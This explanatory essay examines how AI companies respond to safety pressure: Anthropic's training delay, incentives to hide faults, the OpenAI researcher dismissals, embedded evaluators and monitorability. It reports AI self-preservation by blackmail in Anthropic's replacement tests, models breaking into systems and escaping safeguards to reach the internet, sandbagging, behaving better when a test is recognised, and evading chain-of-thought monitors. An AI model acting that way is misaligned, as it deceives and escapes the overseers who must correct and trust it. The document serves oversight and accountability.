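Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work in recent months, and more than 100 others were now following, including senior leaders from the teams that build the models. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

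The table compares the announcement with what campaigners had asked for.

| Request | Anthropic's announcement | Granted? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban recursive self-improvement (November 19 protesters) | A 14-day wait before each new frontier model helps build others | Only a small part |
| Stop the drive for it immediately (Aguirre) | Research continues | No |
| Push for a law that stops competitors too (Aguirre) | Asked Congress to slow all frontier developers | Partly |
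| Develop international tools for pacing AI (July letter) | Mostly proposals for American law | Partly |
| Pause when the danger is too great (the pledge dropped in February) | One pretraining run delayed, for longer if safety work falls behind | Partly |
| Halt all AI research and lobby for a treaty (Callender) | One pretraining run delayed | No |
| Put "AI might kill everyone" on every product (Callender) | No such warning | No |

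The staff transfers do not directly meet any of these requests, but they may matter as much as the delay if the people stay in their new jobs.

Outsiders can't easily check any of the main promises, because they can't see when a pretraining run begins or which model a researcher is using on a given day. To fix this, Amodei proposed requiring every frontier developer to admit independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Until those evaluators are in place, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own statements about the 14 days.

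### How much time it buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics cared more about how long the changes would delay dangerous AI, which the six-week figure did not measure.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its staff and models can find better methods to use when training starts.

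The 14-day wait did better in his model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very wide distributions, produced by a model of something that has never happened.

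Another weakness of the wait is that it applies only to the newest model. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every 60 days (an invented number), its researchers would go without the latest one for just under a quarter of the time, and could use the previous one in the meantime.

The statistician Olle Häggström sharply criticized the rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calculated that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of Claude, the rule would delay that by 6 × 14 = 84 days, assuming nothing progresses during each 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and after reading the new essay he changed the 50 to 85.

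Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop whether or not anyone else does. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in the weeks before the announcement. Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

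Lifland does not fully agree with either man. He called the essay a step in the right direction and supported Amodei's requests for mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a deal with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. If he is right, no promise Anthropic makes alone can be enough, though practicing a short wait might still show whether a longer one would work.

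### Did the campaign cause the delay?

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic acted "proactively", "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". This leaves open whether criticism influenced the decision.

Callender's hunger strike and the protest probably had little to do with the training date, although the announcement came eleven days after the protest and on the eighth day of the strike. The staff transfers had begun months earlier, and fixing 18,000 security problems would have taken more than a week. The announcement met none of Callender's conditions, and he was still outside the building on December 2, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

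Several other explanations fit at least as well. A more capable model is more worth stealing, so Anthropic had its own reasons to tighten security first. The break-ins by its own models, which it discovered in July, would worry a careful company even without a campaign. They also gave campaigners some of their best arguments, so the effect of the break-ins is hard to separate from the effect of the campaign. The run might also have been delayed for ordinary technical reasons, which would look the same from outside.

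Anthropic also had a political motive. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were building. A company that wants to influence the law is more convincing if it has already accepted some of the burden. Unlike a voluntary waiting period, a legal one would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

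The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it seemed to. OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after one got around security safeguards to reach the internet, so a major competitor had slowed down too. Anthropic's shares also rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the news. Managers couldn't have counted on that rise, and the delay may not explain all of it, because rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company hadn't confirmed the rumors.

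The case for outside influence is stronger for the 14-day wait, which restricts exactly the practice critics objected to and has no obvious commercial benefit. The AI Futures Project had already written about the same idea under the name "deployment lags". Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers, whom the company would find hard to replace, had broken with Anthropic in recent months. But they didn't speak for all the staff. Axios had reported days earlier that some employees expected humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, an idea Amodei publicly rejected.

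Most likely, long-running criticism from researchers inside and around the company helped produce the waiting period, while security and Anthropic's own worries did more to delay the training run. So far Anthropic has largely absorbed the pressure, because Claude still helps build its successors, with a two-week gap after each major model. Still, a company gives up more by accepting a six-week delay than by forming a committee or publishing a report.

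### The leaked bill

An earlier dispute shows more clearly how Anthropic responded to criticism. On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators of AI models to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, although states have done most of the regulating so far. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported that month.

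Six weeks later, Amodei's essay was closer to the critics on all three points. He wanted government agencies, or organizations they license, to test frontier models, and he wanted the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a defined administrative process. He wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" for state laws, with states free to go further in most areas.

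Anthropic almost certainly promised to rewrite the bill because of criticism, since it made the promise in direct reply to a specific complaint. The other two changes are weaker evidence that pressure worked, because Amodei had already called for mandatory outside testing and government power to block unsafe models in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, according to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). The leaked bill was weaker than that position, so on those points the November essay mostly returned to what he had already said publicly.

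Changing a draft is also much easier than changing how a company does research, and the phrase "most areas" allows exceptions. But if Anthropic takes a new version to Congress, critics can compare it with the leaked one clause by clause, which they can't do with a training run.

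## How hidden AI failures become public, and what pressure does then

A developer that finds a serious fault in its own AI can tell the public or keep quiet. In 2026 OpenAI kept quiet about its agents on the German wiki, while Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models and announced three. Campaigners want more companies to search for faults and publish what they find, but some kinds of pressure give companies a reason not to search or to keep their findings private.

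### When silence is cheaper

A company's expected loss from hiding a fault is the chance that someone discovers it multiplied by the loss if they do. If that is smaller than the loss from revealing the fault, the company can expect to lose less by staying silent.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer learns that its model sometimes deceives users. Announcing this would cost $40 million in lost business and extra work. If it says nothing, there is a 2 percent chance that someone else will expose the fault later. The company would then lose $500 million, because it would also have to explain the cover-up.

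| Situation | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of revealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 2% × $500m = $10m | $40m | Hide |
| A campaign doubles the loss if discovered | 2% × $1,000m = $20m | $40m | Hide |
| The chance of discovery rises to 10% | 10% × $500m = $50m | $40m | Reveal |
| The chance is 10%, but critics punish honest disclosure | 10% × $500m = $50m | $80m | Hide |

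A campaign that only increased the loss from exposure would have to raise it above $2 billion before the company had a financial reason to disclose the failure. Volkswagen lost far more than that, but even a huge loss doesn't deter people who think nobody will find out.

The last row presents a dilemma for campaigners. If they attack a company for admitting a fault, other companies learn to keep quiet. But if they go easy on every company that confesses, a developer could report a fault and leave it unfixed with little consequence. It seems better to criticise how a company responds to the fault, and to ask its competitors to run the same tests.

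Real managers can't quantify these things, and some publish bad news because they think they should. But a company that usually does the right thing will find it harder to be honest when honesty would hurt the business.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, contained plenty of material for the company's critics. It described a test in which the model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison called this one of the card's most entertaining details and noted that it attracted a lot of media attention.

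The next month Anthropic published a larger study of 16 leading models from several developers. According to beSpacific's summary, *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers gave the models harmless business goals at fictional companies and let them send emails and read sensitive information. They then told a model that it faced replacement, or changed the company's direction to conflict with the model's goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer acted against the company when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

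VentureBeat put the highest blackmail rate, 96 percent, in its headline and wrote that the models "deliberately chose harmful actions". Fortune (2025) also covered the blackmail and spying, but included Anthropic's explanation that it had designed the tests to limit the models' choices. Because of that design, the 96 percent rate doesn't show how often a model would blackmail people in ordinary use.

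Testing competitors' models probably made the study less damaging to Anthropic, because the bad publicity covered the whole industry. It also prevented the other developers from avoiding the subject by staying silent.

Companies seem to have published more about deception after this. Anthropic released the code for its test, and UK Government BEIS's *Agentic Misalignment* offers a version adapted for Inspect, a tool for testing models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. OpenAI's research site now has a page for misalignment reports, and the company admitted in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex that the model sometimes sandbagged.

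However, this is weak evidence that bad headlines do no harm. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-focused company, so a frightening test result hurts it less than it would most firms and may even help it. New laws also encouraged companies to publish. And, as the wiki episode suggests, outsiders can't count the tests that companies ran and chose not to mention.

Speaking openly about danger can also draw criticism from politicians. In October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Dario Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). Moreno was objecting to Amodei's warnings rather than to a test result, but a manager with an alarming result to publish might expect similar criticism.

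### What employees can say

Employees can make discovery much more likely. Suppose 50 people know about the fault in the invented example, and each has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. Hiding the fault then costs nearly $200 million on average, more than revealing it would. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the overall chance falls to about 5 percent and the expected cost to about $24 million, which makes hiding the fault cheaper again. The real chances aren't independent, because colleagues influence one another, but a rule that frightens each employee a little can still make a leak much less likely.

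Until 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it later, could lose equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained the agreement and described these terms in a passage quoted by Willison.

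OpenAI backed down within about a week of Piper's first story. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents signed by Altman and other executives suggested he had known. His signature doesn't prove he had read the provision, but it made his apology less convincing.

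Reporters and former staff quickly won a real concession here. OpenAI gave up little by meeting the demand, and compliance was easy to check because any former employee could read the new letter. But ordinary confidentiality agreements still applied, so a former employee who could now call the company reckless might still break a contract by publishing the test results that proved it.

Insiders can get enormous attention even without such documents. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit over concern that AI might escape human control and posted his resignation letter in September 2026. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported more than 100 million views within days, and credited the letter with bringing three senators who disagreed about AI onto the same bill. Reuters' *‘AI could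 kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers called for new rules. Reporters could make a story of Coxon's resignation alone because he had helped build the models.

### The October dismissals

Weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's outside review.

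OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and didn't link the firings to METR.

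The researchers give a different account. Korbak says a manager told him, but never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

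Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang was given the access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers can describe only what managers told them. A company that holds dangerous technology needs to control its secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But the effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on who is right. Employees who can't tell which conversations with METR would get them fired will probably talk to METR less.

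In February, Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) made a similar argument, citing a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired an executive who warned about a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she raised. California's SB 53 requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, but the channel helps only if managers act on the reports.

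### What happens when companies must report

A law can also require companies to report, as the United States did for pollution in 1986, two years after a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Under the Toxics Release Inventory, factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but the law doesn't limit the amounts.

James Hamilton found that the publicly traded companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases fell by almost half.

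Disclosure deserves some of the credit for the reported reductions, but so does ordinary regulation, which also became stricter. The factories also estimated their own releases. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the air. The Gujarat trial found the same weakness in audits that plants paid for themselves.

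Restaurant grades are the other standard example. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants to display in January 1998, soon after a television station's hidden cameras showed filthy kitchens. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores rose by about 5 percent and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

The second result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in 2019 with better data. They noted that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the southern part of the state before the grades began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Restaurants' scores did rise, but there is no good evidence that the grades reduced hospitalizations.

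A duty to report AI incidents could go wrong because developers count their own incidents, and the count may fall while the danger stays the same. For example, a company that has 10 serious incidents in a year and looks hard for them might find 8, while a company that has 30 and barely looks might find 3. If both report honestly, the careless company appears much safer, and a campaign that ranks companies by reported incidents would punish the careful one. To compare the counts fairly, someone has to check how hard each company looked.

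### Putting evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to let outsiders do some of this checking, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's promise followed a similar one from Anthropic, and Amodei now wants Congress to require such access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do this kind of work, but the argument is sound. Someone who sees only the finished model also can't tell whether staff ignored an alarm two months before.

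On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on their announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
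| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and also publishes findings |

OpenAI controls the assessors' access and gives them less than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, which would put off most whistleblowers. Sydney Von Arx, one of the two researchers who found the agents on the German wiki, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal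 Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz agreed that the program falls short of the promise, but was glad that OpenAI had started it with credible partners without being forced to.

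He is right on both points. Six weeks of supervised access is much better than none. But "employee-like access" was an unusually easy promise to check, because people know that an employee can read Slack.

Payment is a less visible problem. METR took no money for its recent investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic, only free use of their models. But Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, but OpenAI still chooses its assessors, much as factories chose their auditors.

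OpenAI may also redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Under the terms Apollo negotiated, OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its report. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these as "meta-transparency" rights that are essential to the pilot.

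METR had similar rights when it reported on Anthropic earlier in November. If readers know what is missing from a report, they can at least judge how much to trust the rest.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use. For a finding about deception, it mostly gives the company time to prepare its answer, so a fixed limit on the delay would help.

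Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. In the Gujarat trial, the regulator could cut off a polluting plant's electricity. An AI company that gets a bad report from Apollo faces no comparable penalty apart from the publicity.

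### Faults the developer can't see

Everything so far assumes that somebody at the company knows about the fault, but sometimes nobody does. An employee can't leak a problem that no one has noticed, and a company that reports zero incidents may be honest.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, makes this more likely because the model can behave better in tests than it would elsewhere. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

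In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55.1 percent of the time when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and 6.5 percent of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so other things may have differed between the two groups of runs. If a later model had the same two rates and recognised nine tests in ten, its developer would measure a blackmail rate of about 11 percent (0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 55.1), roughly a fifth of the rate when the model believed the situation was real.

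Developers can also monitor models as they work, commonly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This works only if the model does its important reasoning in writing and doesn't adjust what it writes for the reader. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining helps models reason without writing anything down, and that later training can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

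*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., UK AI Security Institute, 2026) likewise found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

A company decides how hard to look for faults it doesn't yet know about. If it expects heavy criticism for whatever it finds, it has a reason to look less, so punishing honest disclosure may do even more damage with unknown faults than with known ones.

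### What a campaign could still ask for

Campaigners can ask for a better search without knowing what is wrong with a model. They could start by demanding that evaluators be allowed to speak to any employee in private, read internal messages and choose what to examine. Outsiders could check fairly well whether a company complies, because evaluators with rights like Apollo's can tell the public when it refuses. The three dismissed researchers also asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Publishing such rules would place almost no burden on the company, and would help the remaining staff whoever was right about the dismissals.

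Staffing is harder to check. A company can announce that it has moved a hundred people to safety work, as Anthropic did, but outsiders can't see what those people do or whether they stay. It would help if evaluators confirmed the numbers each year, along with the share of computing power used to look for faults.

A campaign can also demand delay, such as a minimum period between training a model and using it widely inside the company. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to make models safer (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). A model that behaves well in every test in June may do the same in December, so the extra time helps mainly when researchers use it to build tests that the model doesn't recognise. Korbak and colleagues similarly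 demand that companies not make models even harder to monitor while still relying on monitoring for safety.

Publication is the easiest of the four to ask for. A developer could list every safety evaluation it ran, including those with unclear results, and report how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. It could also publish the code for some tests, as Anthropic did with the blackmail scenarios, so that outsiders can repeat them. It shouldn't publish every test, because a later model might learn them during training. Embedded evaluators could see the unpublished tests and report whether the results match what the company has told the public.
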